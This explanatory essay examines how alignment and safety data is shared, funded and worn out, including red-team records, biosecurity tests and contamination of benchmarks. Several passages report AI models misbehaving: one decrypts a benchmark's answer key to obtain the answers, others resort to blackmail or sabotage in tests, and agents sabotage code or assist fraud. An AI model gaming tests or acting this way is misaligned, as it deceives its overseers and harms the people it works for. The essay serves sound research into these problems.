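Some alignment data should not be given to everyone, although the usual advice for goods that cost nothing to copy is to pay for them once and share them freely. Red-team data and tests of dangerous knowledge can help attackers, and even a harmless test measures little once models have trained on its questions.

### How safety data can help an attacker

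A red-team record documents a weakness and the prompt that exposed it. Until the developer fixes the weakness, the record is as useful to an attacker as to the developer. It may remain useful to attackers long after the fix, because other models can share the weakness and the developer can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Publishing classifier data carries a related risk, because attackers can use the labelled examples to estimate what the classifier will block.

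The questions in a test of biological or cyber knowledge show what experts think an attacker would need to know, and the answer key supplies some of it. Someone could also train a model until it scored well on the test. But defenders need similar questions to find out whether a model has dangerous knowledge, and a test containing nothing that could interest an attacker would probably be of little use for this.

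### What WMDP left out

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) was an early attempt to publish such a test safely. Li, Pan and colleagues released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $48 each. Researchers could use them to estimate how much dangerous knowledge a model had and to try out "unlearning" methods that remove it. Labs kept most of their own tests of this kind private, which the team thought was holding back research.

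The team asked about subjects that lead up to the most dangerous knowledge, resemble it or form one part of it, rather than asking about that knowledge directly. It immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, which caused the most concern, two more specialists checked every question. Outside lawyers helped assess whether the questions complied with US export controls.

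The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions, about 7% of the biology total, and kept them private. Two open models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. At least for those models, the published questions were a reasonable substitute for the ones too dangerous to publish. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, though a model with a high score may still be unable to plan one.

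SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that worked on WMDP, controls access to a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test unlearning. Applicants fill in an online form with their names, institutions and collaborators, and agree not to share the collection. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the form mainly stops people from getting them all in one place.

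### From public questions to restricted access

Newer biology tests release much less. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureBio's test of how models handle risky requests. The test has 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from ordinary users, and 144 that it should answer. Organisations with a record in AI safety research can ask for the data, and a public tracker shows how leading models perform.

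Across 52 models, the refusal rate on the risky prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. On one topic, most models answered every prompt. The paper identifies this topic only by a code, so it discloses the gap without telling attackers where it is.

Some test questions are withheld because they are dangerous. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, published two sample tasks from a set of 107 that two biotechnology companies had made, and restricted access to the full set. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test that AI companies run before they release models, leaves one hazardous prompt out of its paper. Questions are also withheld to keep the answers out of training data, which is why *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) keeps its full test set private. Researchers who want it have to contact the authors.

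Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose a more elaborate system for the data that trains specialised biology models. It would have five levels of control and leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. They have some evidence that controls could work. Two biology models did worse on tasks involving viruses when developers left certain viral data out of training.

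For especially sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, where researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and only results that pass a risk check can leave. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records, though not for large AI training runs. A red-team collection could be set up the same way, so that a developer could submit a classifier and get back its error rates but not the prompts.

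Deciding which data needs this treatment may be harder than building the system. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, who helped design the five levels, as saying that there is no expert-backed guidance yet on which data poses a meaningful risk.

### When is another copy worth the risk?

A simple rule helps to decide who should get a copy. Let B be the benefit if one more recipient has the data, p the chance that this recipient leaks it, and H the harm that a leak would do. The owner should share the data if

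p × H < B, or equivalently p < B/H

With a benefit of $10 million and a harm of $2 billion, the cutoff is a 0.5% chance of a leak. If a recipient has a 0.3% chance of leaking the data, the expected harm is $6 million and the owner should share a copy. At 1%, the expected harm is $20 million and the owner should refuse. *BioDisclose* (2026), another biology test, states a similar rule without numbers, releasing material only where its scientific value outweighs the added risk of misuse.

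H should include only the harm that the leak adds. If attackers can find the same information in a textbook, H is small and even a careless recipient may pass. Publishing the data is like setting p to 100%, so it makes sense only if the total benefit to everyone exceeds the harm. The WMDP team made roughly this judgment about the questions it kept.

Small risks add up when many people have a copy. If 50 recipients each have an independent 0.3% chance of leaking the data, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will, and the expected harm is about $280 million. Sharing the data is still worthwhile if each recipient gains $10 million, for a total of $500 million. But for a recipient that gains only $1 million, the highest acceptable chance of a leak falls to 0.05%. The data should therefore go to a limited group, which makes it a club good even if nobody wants to charge for it.

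An owner can also spend money to reduce the risk. Suppose a secure environment costs $1 million and lowers one recipient's chance of a leak from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm falls from $20 million to $4 million. A recipient that gains $10 million from the data can now use it, leaving $5 million after subtracting the remaining expected harm and the cost of the environment.

The rule can be awkward to apply when the least careful developer needs the data most. In the BioTIER tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, so an attacker would have gained little by trying the other models. Helping the developers of such models might protect the public more than helping a lab whose models already refuse nearly all such prompts. But a developer that has invested little in safeguards may also have done little to secure its files.

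### Why a lab draws the line elsewhere

A lab that decides for itself will compare its own gain with its own loss. Suppose another company offers it $10 million for the data, and the lab would bear only $100 million of the $2 billion harm, because the rest would fall on strangers and the lab could never compensate them all. The lab would then sell if the chance of a leak were below 10%, a cutoff 20 times society's. It would sell to a buyer with a 5% chance of leaking the data, even though the expected harm is $100 million.

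The same lab can be too strict with people who don't pay. If an academic group could do $10 million worth of good with the data, but the lab would gain only $100,000 in reputation, its cutoff is 0.1%. It would turn away a group with a 0.3% chance of a leak, although society would be better off if the group had the data. In general,

lab's cutoff = society's cutoff × (lab's share of the benefit / lab's share of the harm)

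We should therefore expect labs to share too much data with paying partners and too little with outside researchers. Making labs liable for the full harm would correct only the oversharing, and only if they could afford to pay.

Nobody knows p or H with any precision. If the harm were $20 billion instead of $2 billion, society's cutoff in the example would be 0.05%. The rule is still useful because it shows what someone has to believe to justify a release or a refusal.

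### How a test wears out

SWE-bench Verified, the coding test with the faulty problems, is the best-documented case of a public test losing its value. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the faults were only part of the reason. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original solution or details of the wording for some tasks, and Google's model needed only a task's ID to do so.

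Contamination is one way for a test to lose its value. The other is saturation, when the best models answer nearly every question correctly and the test can no longer tell them apart. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine the two in a model of what a test score tells the public:

score = true quality + bias + noise / B

Here B is the validity of the test, and is unrelated to the benefit in the rule for sharing. If validity halves, the random error in the scores doubles. Validity is a weighted sum over the questions, and each question contributes

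φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is largest when a question's difficulty matches the capability of the best models. As models improve, easy questions contribute less, and more of the test's value comes from the hard ones. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers or their models already know about what to expect. An exposure of 0.5 halves a question's contribution.

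A worn-out test needs new questions near the limit of what models can do. Esposito and Zhang argue that few people can write them, because the work takes deep professional knowledge, an understanding of how AI models fail and skill in designing tests. They therefore assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last, so replacement costs rise faster and faster as models improve.

Private makers also spend too little on this work, because regulators, customers and the public benefit from accurate scores without paying for the test. Suppose spending I million dollars on a test produces 2√I million dollars of social value. The efficient budget is $1 million, but a maker that collects half the value would spend only $250,000. Esposito and Zhang also expect companies to produce too many tests that make their own models look good.

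The paper calls a good test a public good, but that term doesn't quite fit private tests or published tests that can be contaminated. The argument about underinvestment still holds, because it requires only that the maker can't collect the test's full value.

Its evidence on costs is weaker. The wage data covers just over 1,000 professionals and comes from micro1, a vendor that sells expert labour and benefits if customers believe that experts are scarce. On average, they earned about 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, or $28 an hour for somebody who normally earns $100. Difficult work therefore pays better, but the cost of replacing a test would also depend on how many hours each question takes and how many questions fail review. The paper doesn't measure how either changes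 as models improve.

The argument about difficulty also applies less to some safety tests than to tests of ability. A prompt that checks whether a model will refuse a dangerous request doesn't need to be beyond the model's ability. It is more likely to stop being useful because developers train on it or because the model detects the test. Replacing it may require a new idea but not a rare subject expert.

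### Private questions, public procedures

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions private while publishing how the institution works. Outsiders should know who governs the test, how it chooses its experts, how it checks for contamination and when it retires old questions. In their model, a test loses a fraction of its validity each year and regains some through new questions. If a private test loses 20% a year and a public one 50%, the same number of new questions can sustain 2.5 times as much validity in the private test. (The percentages are assumptions for the illustration.)

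Some testers already work partly this way. SecureBio has published its rules for assessing models. It discloses its funding, doesn't let developers control its research, and says in its public reports when a developer gave it too little access. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, testers commonly publish one set of questions for developers to experiment with and keep another private.

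The maker can also prepare for a leak. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes setting aside a random selection of questions when the test is made, and releasing them separately or only on request. An auditor can then compare how a model handles the two sets. Because the questions were split at random, a clear difference suggests that the model has seen the published ones. BioTIER's makers have also held back some prompts for checking.

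Keeping test questions private stops a model from training on them, but it doesn't prevent four other ways of getting an unearned score that Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) describe in *Benchmark Contamination*. The model may have trained on the document a question came from, on news of the event it has to predict, or on so many similar questions that it can follow the pattern. It may also find the answer during the test. None of the 41 model reports and evaluation papers they audited addressed all five problems.

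The last route is becoming more important as models gain access to tools. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes how a model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the protected answers. Anthropic later found 11 unintended solutions in one set of results from that test and lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The effect was small, but a developer has to read the records of each run to know that.

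Private testing can also be slow. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that sending every model to a trusted third party creates bottlenecks. Publishing new questions regularly avoids the bottlenecks, but the questions soon end up in developers' training data, so somebody has to keep paying for more.

### Who can control access?

The four sources of supply differ in how many people have to see the data and in what they gain by sharing it.

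| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | Few people outside the company need to see the data | The lab alone decides who gets it, and may be testing its own product |
| Data vendors | Contracts can limit what each customer does with the data | Many contractors and customers handle it, and each new sale brings in money |
| Philanthropy and government | They can vet recipients without needing to sell to them | Vetting and security need permanent staff, whom short grants may not cover |
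| Token networks | They can recruit many attackers quickly | Anonymous participants have to see the data to score it |

Labs are probably best at keeping their own red-team data from leaking. They also have commercial reasons for secrecy, so they give up little by being careful. A vendor can be careful too, but the Mercor breach showed that one break-in can expose work for several customers.

A charity or public institute is better placed to run a shared test because it doesn't need to sell the questions or make its own model look good. Governments have begun to buy this service. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports a biology contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a share of an EU AI Office contract to supply biology tests. The organisation still needs money to protect its files, and a small non-profit may be an easier target for thieves than a lab.

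Token networks are a poor fit for dangerous data. Validators rerun each prompt, so strangers see the attack before its value is judged. Aurelius also plans to make its core datasets open. In principle, special hardware could process the data without showing it to the people who run the machines, but Bloomfield and colleagues say reliably hiding data throughout research is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. A network could still produce harmless material, such as ordinary conversations or examples of good advice.

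### What secrecy costs

Restricting access shuts out some people who would have used the data well. BioTIER sensibly requires a record in AI safety research, but this makes it harder for newcomers to build one. If a restriction excluded 50 research groups that would each have gained $200,000 from the data, the loss would be $10 million. The restriction would then be a mistake if releasing the data would do only $1 million of harm.

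Outsiders also can't check claims about data they can't see. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If a private safety test had as many faults, outsiders could not find them, and its owner might not look.

Results can also be hard to interpret without the questions. When SecureBio ran BioTIER again in July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the risky prompts was 15 percentage points lower than in May, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 28 points higher. Readers can see these changes in the tracker, but they can't read the prompts to judge how much the changes matter.

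A compromise is to give one independent group full access to the data so that it can check the owner's claims. If a leak would do $2 billion of harm and the group has a 0.3% chance of causing one, the expected harm is $6 million, and the check has to be worth more than that. It could well be if several governments rely on the test to decide whether a model is safe to release.

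## Is too little alignment data being produced?

The world has too little alignment data if spending another dollar on it would prevent more than a dollar of harm, counting harm to everyone. To show this directly, someone would have to add data and measure how much harm fell. The travel agency could do this for everyday errors by giving half its customers a chatbot trained on extra data and comparing complaints. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of test. Suppose a $1 million dataset would lower the chance of a $10 billion accident in a given year from 1% to 0.99%. The dataset would just pay for itself, but researchers would need to observe about 15 million years of use with it and 15 million without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

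The available evidence is therefore indirect. It gives little support for a general shortage but points to gaps in several kinds of data.

### Comparing spending with losses

The earlier model of accident losses offers a rough test. In that model, 1% more data costs 1% of current spending on data and cuts losses by about β%. More data is worth buying until the two amounts are equal, so at the efficient amount

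spending on data = β × remaining losses

With β = 0.5 and spending of $1 billion a year, more data would be worthwhile as long as accidents still cost society more than $2 billion a year. (These amounts, and the ones in the next paragraph, are assumptions.)

A $10 trillion catastrophe with a one-in-1,000 chance each year adds $10 billion to expected annual losses. If the chance is one in 100,000, it adds only $100 million. Two people who disagree only about this probability can therefore disagree about whether there is a shortage. The test also assumes that data reduces the risk of catastrophe as quickly as it reduces other losses, which nobody has shown.

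### Counting datasets

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Nine appeared by the end of 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Academics and non-profits produced 69 of the 144 without industry co-authors, and companies produced 30 on their own. *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025) listed 149 datasets in April 2025.

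The totals partly reflect how hard people searched. The catalogue began with 44 datasets in January 2024. Suggestions from other researchers added 51, and references in papers added 49. Each dataset also counts equally in the totals, although the smallest has 40 prompts and the largest has 21.5 million questions.

More recent surveys have counted more tests, using different definitions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 tests. For AI agents alone, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found 40, and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found 80.

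The coverage of the datasets is more informative than their number. Of the 144 in the SafetyPrompts review, 112 are only for testing, and just six consist of good example conversations written for training. Labs make training examples privately, so this shows a shortage of open training data rather than of training data in general. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of 210 tests check only for known risks in predetermined ways, and that two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Of the 40 agent tests, only six examine a model's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. These gaps are real, but the counts don't show how valuable it would be to fill them.

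### Languages

Of the 144 datasets, 113 are entirely in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers whose datasets cover 111 other languages very unevenly. About 90% of these datasets include a language with plentiful digital resources, and fewer than 8% include one with almost none. Many of the papers relied on machine translation, which keeps the original author's idea of what is harmful. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that institutions in richer countries make most red-team datasets, so harms to people elsewhere may go unexamined.

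In August, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that English still dominated both tests and training methods. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only a few papers deal with multilingual training data.

Some imbalance between languages is efficient, because a dataset for a million speakers costs about as much to write as one for a billion but protects far fewer people. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises evidence that good behaviour learned from English data carries over to other languages only unreliably, so English data may not be enough. It also cites a survey of nearly 300 papers, which found that even widely used languages other than English get minimal attention. These languages are the most convincing case of a shortage, because they have many speakers.

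### Old tests and borrowed questions

Röttger and colleagues also looked at which open safety datasets developers had used to test 29 leading models as of July 2024. Developers reported results on such datasets for 13 of the models and used only 14 datasets in total. The five most popular dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of all the datasets were newer. Two of those five require a model to finish a piece of text, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

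Developers keep using old tests partly because they can compare a new model's score with earlier ones, even though many of the questions have probably entered training data by now. These developers had enough tests to choose from, so paying for more would have achieved little unless the new ones were better or easier to run.

Researchers have also been reusing more data. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their entries from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. Reuse is a sensible way to save money when data is non-rival, but it also copies the original's mistakes and gaps. The increase could mean that the field has matured, as the reviewers suggest, or that researchers can't afford original data.

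### Do the tests duplicate each other?

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts in five open datasets by meaning. It found six main kinds of harm, which the datasets cover to different degrees. For example, Gretel's dataset concentrates on privacy, and another on self-harm.

For the survey of agent tests, Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four tests and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than chance would produce. If the tests had duplicated each other, the same models should have ranked highest on each. Some disagreement is natural because the tests cover different risks, but it can also mean that a test is unreliable.

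Public tests show little sign of wasteful duplication. Private tests may overlap more. Of the 16 model releases in the SafetyPrompts review that reported safety results, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed data, so outsiders can't tell whether several labs paid for the same questions.

### Safety's share of the money

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research concerned safety. The share of money looks even smaller. Stanford's AI Index reports that private investors put $67 billion into American AI companies in 2023. Fox estimates that less than $400 million a year goes to alignment, which is less than about 0.6% of that amount.

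That comparison is unfair to the companies, because they spent some of the $67 billion on reliability, monitoring, security and cleaner data. If 5% went to such work, that would be about $3.4 billion, more than eight times Fox's figure. Labs could settle this by publishing what they spend, but they rarely do, and their promises are a poor substitute for spending figures. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team responsible within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team never got that share.

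Even an accurate figure for alignment data's share of spending would not show whether too little is being produced. A carmaker spends less on brakes than on engines, but that doesn't mean the brakes are inadequate.

### A little data can go a long way

The main argument against there being a shortage is that a small, well-chosen dataset can greatly change a model's behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained Claude on ethical advice.

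Their results also allow a rough estimate of β. When they expanded a set of scenarios resembling their tests from about 29 million to 85 million tokens, bad behaviour fell from about 3% to 1%. This implies that β is about 1, so doubling the data halves the bad behaviour. The estimate is imprecise, since a true final rate between 0.5% and 1.5% would put β between about 0.6 and 1.7. Improving the answers by including the reasons for good behaviour cut the rate by about four fifths. At β = 1, a developer would need about five times as much data to get the same reduction.

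Adding variety can also take little work. The team added descriptions of software tools to its existing chat exercises and varied the instructions, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools weren't useful for those requests, the model improved faster on tests of whether it would resort to blackmail or sabotage.

AI can also do some of the research. Anthropic has used AI agents to devise training fixes for ten alignment failures, and has released the software that runs the agents. It warns that its tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training.

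A lab can appear to have enough alignment data when it doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios resembling a test improved its score on that test but not on a broader automated check. Cheap training data therefore makes good tests more valuable, because a developer can easily fix the measured problem and still miss the wider one.

### Text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add text about well-behaved AI before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted well.

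The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options. The ordinary model picked the bad option 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents picked it 9% of the time. On 1,503 further questions, for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the two rates to 31% and 22%.

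Much of the benefit survived post-training, even when the documents were added only at the very end of earlier training. After post-training, a model that had seen 500 million tokens of them at the end chose badly about 15% of the time, compared with 13% for one that had seen ten times as many from the start. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

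These results are impressive but probably too favorable. Each question in the main set had about 2,800 documents describing a similar situation, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a more realistic trial. (Midtraining is a stage between the main pretraining and post-training.) The researchers trained a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then trained it to reason. It did better on the two-option questions than a model trained without the documents, but its average score on tests of agents was no different. On most of the chat tests, documents about badly behaved AI helped as much as those about well-behaved AI, so familiarity with the subject may have mattered more than the examples.

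*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found that a few bad examples can undo the effect of a great deal of such text. The researchers invented a shipping business in which a model chooses either the cheapest crew or the one that satisfies a charter. One model read 190 million tokens about the charter and then trained on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew also satisfied it. When the model later had to choose between the two, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, and the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as strongly as before.

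The team also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the final examples. The model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. Reading about a rule helped, but much less than training on examples of it.

Other results are more encouraging. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on the principles described in their earlier training documents. Kutasov and colleagues cut Claude's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AI, and the effect of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

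The experiments suggest that cheap text can make good examples more effective but can't replace them. A developer still needs examples of most of the behaviour it cares about, and has to find the few examples that teach the opposite behaviour. Spending money to check existing data may therefore do more good than spending it to add more.

### Records of agents misbehaving

Realistic records of agents misbehaving are scarce mainly because researchers lack access to them. Of the 40 agent tests, 34 use simplified sandboxes and only one uses live systems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, but its four case studies can't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

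The companies that run agents have logs of real work. OpenAI built a test of deception from ChatGPT conversations by removing identifying details and choosing the conversations that most reliably led a model to deceive. A university without those conversations could not have made that test, whatever its budget. Paying companies to share their logs might help a little, but they would still worry about privacy and embarrassment.

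### Expert judgment on hard cases

Collecting expert judgments mostly takes money. Having three experts each spend an hour on each of 1,000 difficult cases would cost $450,000 at $150 an hour, the top of the range that Surge's subsidiary advertises. A lab or a large foundation could afford that. Labs already buy such judgments in law and medicine, where they have customers. They have less reason to pay experts to decide when an agent should report a crime by the company that uses it.

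The lack of expert judgment shows in the tests. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those justify their scale properly. The other 22 rely on the researchers' own judgment or a model's, or give no reason. More money would improve this, though it wouldn't produce a single right answer where experts disagree.

### Rare, severe failures

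The main obstacle to producing data on rare, severe failures is methodological. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often a model fails in practice by multiplying its failure rate on a test by the frequency of such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused about 98% of requests in a self-harm test and 95% in a hateful-content test. Since hateful requests are also more common, the estimated rates are about one failure in 90,000 messages for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate. This method can't be used for catastrophes because nobody knows how common the dangerous requests are.

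Computers can run the millions of tests needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure, but nobody knows how to make those tests representative of attacks that haven't happened yet.

Some alignment data is missing only because no one has funded it. Tice and colleagues found that post-training made their best model slightly worse at avoiding bad choices. They blame the open safety data they used, which covers toxic content and misuse rather than deception or power-seeking, and say the field needs open data on catastrophic misalignment. Researchers know how to write such examples, so a donor could pay for them now.

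### What happens to people later

Nobody is paying for data on long-term effects, and researchers lack the method and access to collect it. A user may rate a chatbot's advice highly today and regret two years later that they followed it. An OpenAI test covering twelve fields has rubrics that reward concern for long-term outcomes, but it grades only the answers and doesn't track what happened to people who took the advice. Other scores are no better as substitutes for this data. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

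A proper study would follow similar people who did and didn't get a model's advice, with their consent, for several years. The lab has the conversations, but doctors, employers and banks have most of the records of what happened to those people afterward. The lab that paid for the study would probably have replaced the model by the time the results arrived.

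## Which ways of paying could close the gap?

Money alone would be enough to produce some of the missing data, and the earlier $30 million dataset is a good test of ways to raise the money. The dataset is worth $4 million to each of five labs and $40 million to people outside them. The labs would pay at most $20 million in total, so at least $10 million has to come from elsewhere. In practice, the labs will want to pay less than the dataset is worth to them. If each pays $3 million, other people have to contribute $15 million.

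Existing grant programmes could pay that, and a token network could cover it as long as traders wanted its tokens. Other arrangements are meant to collect the money from the labs, a wider group of donors or whoever causes the harm.

### What the Linguistic Data Consortium pays for

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), at the University of Pennsylvania, has distributed language data to companies and universities since 1992. The consortium's *LDC Timeline* (2013) reports that DARPA, the US defence research agency, provided seed money on condition that the LDC support itself within five years.

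Members of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) pay an annual fee and receive collections of speech and text that it releases that year. According to the LDC, companies paid $24,000 or $27,500 in 2025, depending on how many collections they wanted, and non-profits paid $2,400 or $3,850. Members keep their rights to the data permanently. Companies can use it commercially, while the LDC's *2026 Not-for-Profit Membership* covers only education and non-commercial research. This is a workable version of the different prices Demsetz had in mind, because the LDC can check whether a member is a company without finding out what the data is worth to it.

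*Twenty Years of Language Resource Development and Distribution* (Cieri, Reed and colleagues, 2012) reports that the LDC had distributed more than 84,000 copies to 3,100 organisations by 2012. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the LDC raised its standard fee only once in 30 years.

But the fees cover only distribution. Creating a collection often costs 10 to 1,000 times what a member pays in a year, and the research programmes that need the data pay for that. If each company paid $27,500, it would take about 1,090 companies to fund the $30 million dataset, and more than 360 to fund just the missing $10 million.

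DARPA paid for much of the data because its programmes had several teams work on the same problem, with shared data and a neutral judge. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) is therefore a good precedent for sharing data that a government has already bought and keeping it available, but it doesn't show that members will pay for new data.

Labs also have less reason to join than companies did in 1992, when even the largest companies couldn't easily afford all the language data they needed. Today's labs can buy most of the data that improves their products.

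### Clubs for tests and attacks

MLCommons, an industry non-profit, runs a shared safety test called AILuminate, which contains 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard (MLCommons, 2026). Several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed. MLCommons then split the prompts into a public practice test and a hidden official one, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*.

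A club like this has to keep raising money because tests become less useful over time. MLCommons cites a review of 26 AI benchmarks in which the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100. MLCommons still asks for additional funding, so membership doesn't seem to have solved the funding problem.

In the Frontier Model Forum, a smaller group of companies shares material that is more sensitive. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director (Meserole, 2026). Under an agreement from March 2025, they exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in models. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

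This is barter, which works when each member already has red-team data the others want, and it avoids some duplication. It doesn't commission anything new, so it would not produce the $30 million dataset. Developers outside the club also miss out, including some whose models may need the most help.

A club could raise more by selling the dataset together with something else. Olson argued that groups often pay for a public good by offering benefits that only members receive. Suppose membership also gave each lab a safety certificate worth $3 million. A lab would then pay up to $7 million for the package, and a fee of $6 million from all five would cover the cost of the dataset. This works only if the certificate costs little to provide and labs can't get it elsewhere.

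Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a body that could do this. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to launch it by early 2027 to set standards for testing models and certify outside auditors. It would be patterned on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms and charges them fees. But the law requires most of those firms to belong to FINRA, whereas the labs plan to start without government oversight, so a lab that disliked a $6 million fee could leave.

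### Would a data consortium be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) concludes that joint red-teaming and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because it limits output. Paying jointly for a dataset looks more like red-teaming or sharing reports, since it gives every lab more data.

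The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers further protection. Courts apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts under the Act, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act doesn't protect exchanges of price or marketing information that the project doesn't need.

That limit affects how a consortium should collect money. Knowing what the dataset is worth to each lab would help set fair contributions, but that information could reveal a lab's product plans. A neutral administrator could collect the figures and keep them confidential. The labs should also avoid using the consortium to force down vendors' prices for other data, because buyers can form illegal cartels too.

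Companies have less official guidance on collaboration than they used to. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026) reports that the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and took comments on new ones until late May 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include a safe harbour for AI safety work in the new guidelines.

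The public argument has mostly been about slowing AI down. Companies have asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) accuses four companies of having already coordinated a slowdown.

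Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many of them wanted guidance. Guidance should be enough for a shared dataset, because the law probably already allows it and the main danger is that cautious lawyers will advise against it anyway.

### Prizes and promises to buy

A funder can also offer a prize to whoever first makes a dataset that meets its requirements, then give the data away. A prize needs more outside money than a consortium, because labs that expect to get the data for free won't contribute. It can also waste effort. If three equally good teams each have to spend $30 million for a one-in-three chance of winning, the prize has to be $90 million, more than the dataset's total value of $60 million. Prizes work better when each attempt is cheap, as in Gray Swan's contest for attacks on AI agents.

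The economist Michael Kremer developed a different approach, the advance purchase commitment, for vaccines that rich countries had little reason to buy. Donors promise to add to the price of a product if somebody makes it and users want it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had helped to immunise more than 150 million children. The vaccines were already at a late stage of development, so the programme is better evidence that a commitment can expand supply than that it can lead to a new invention.

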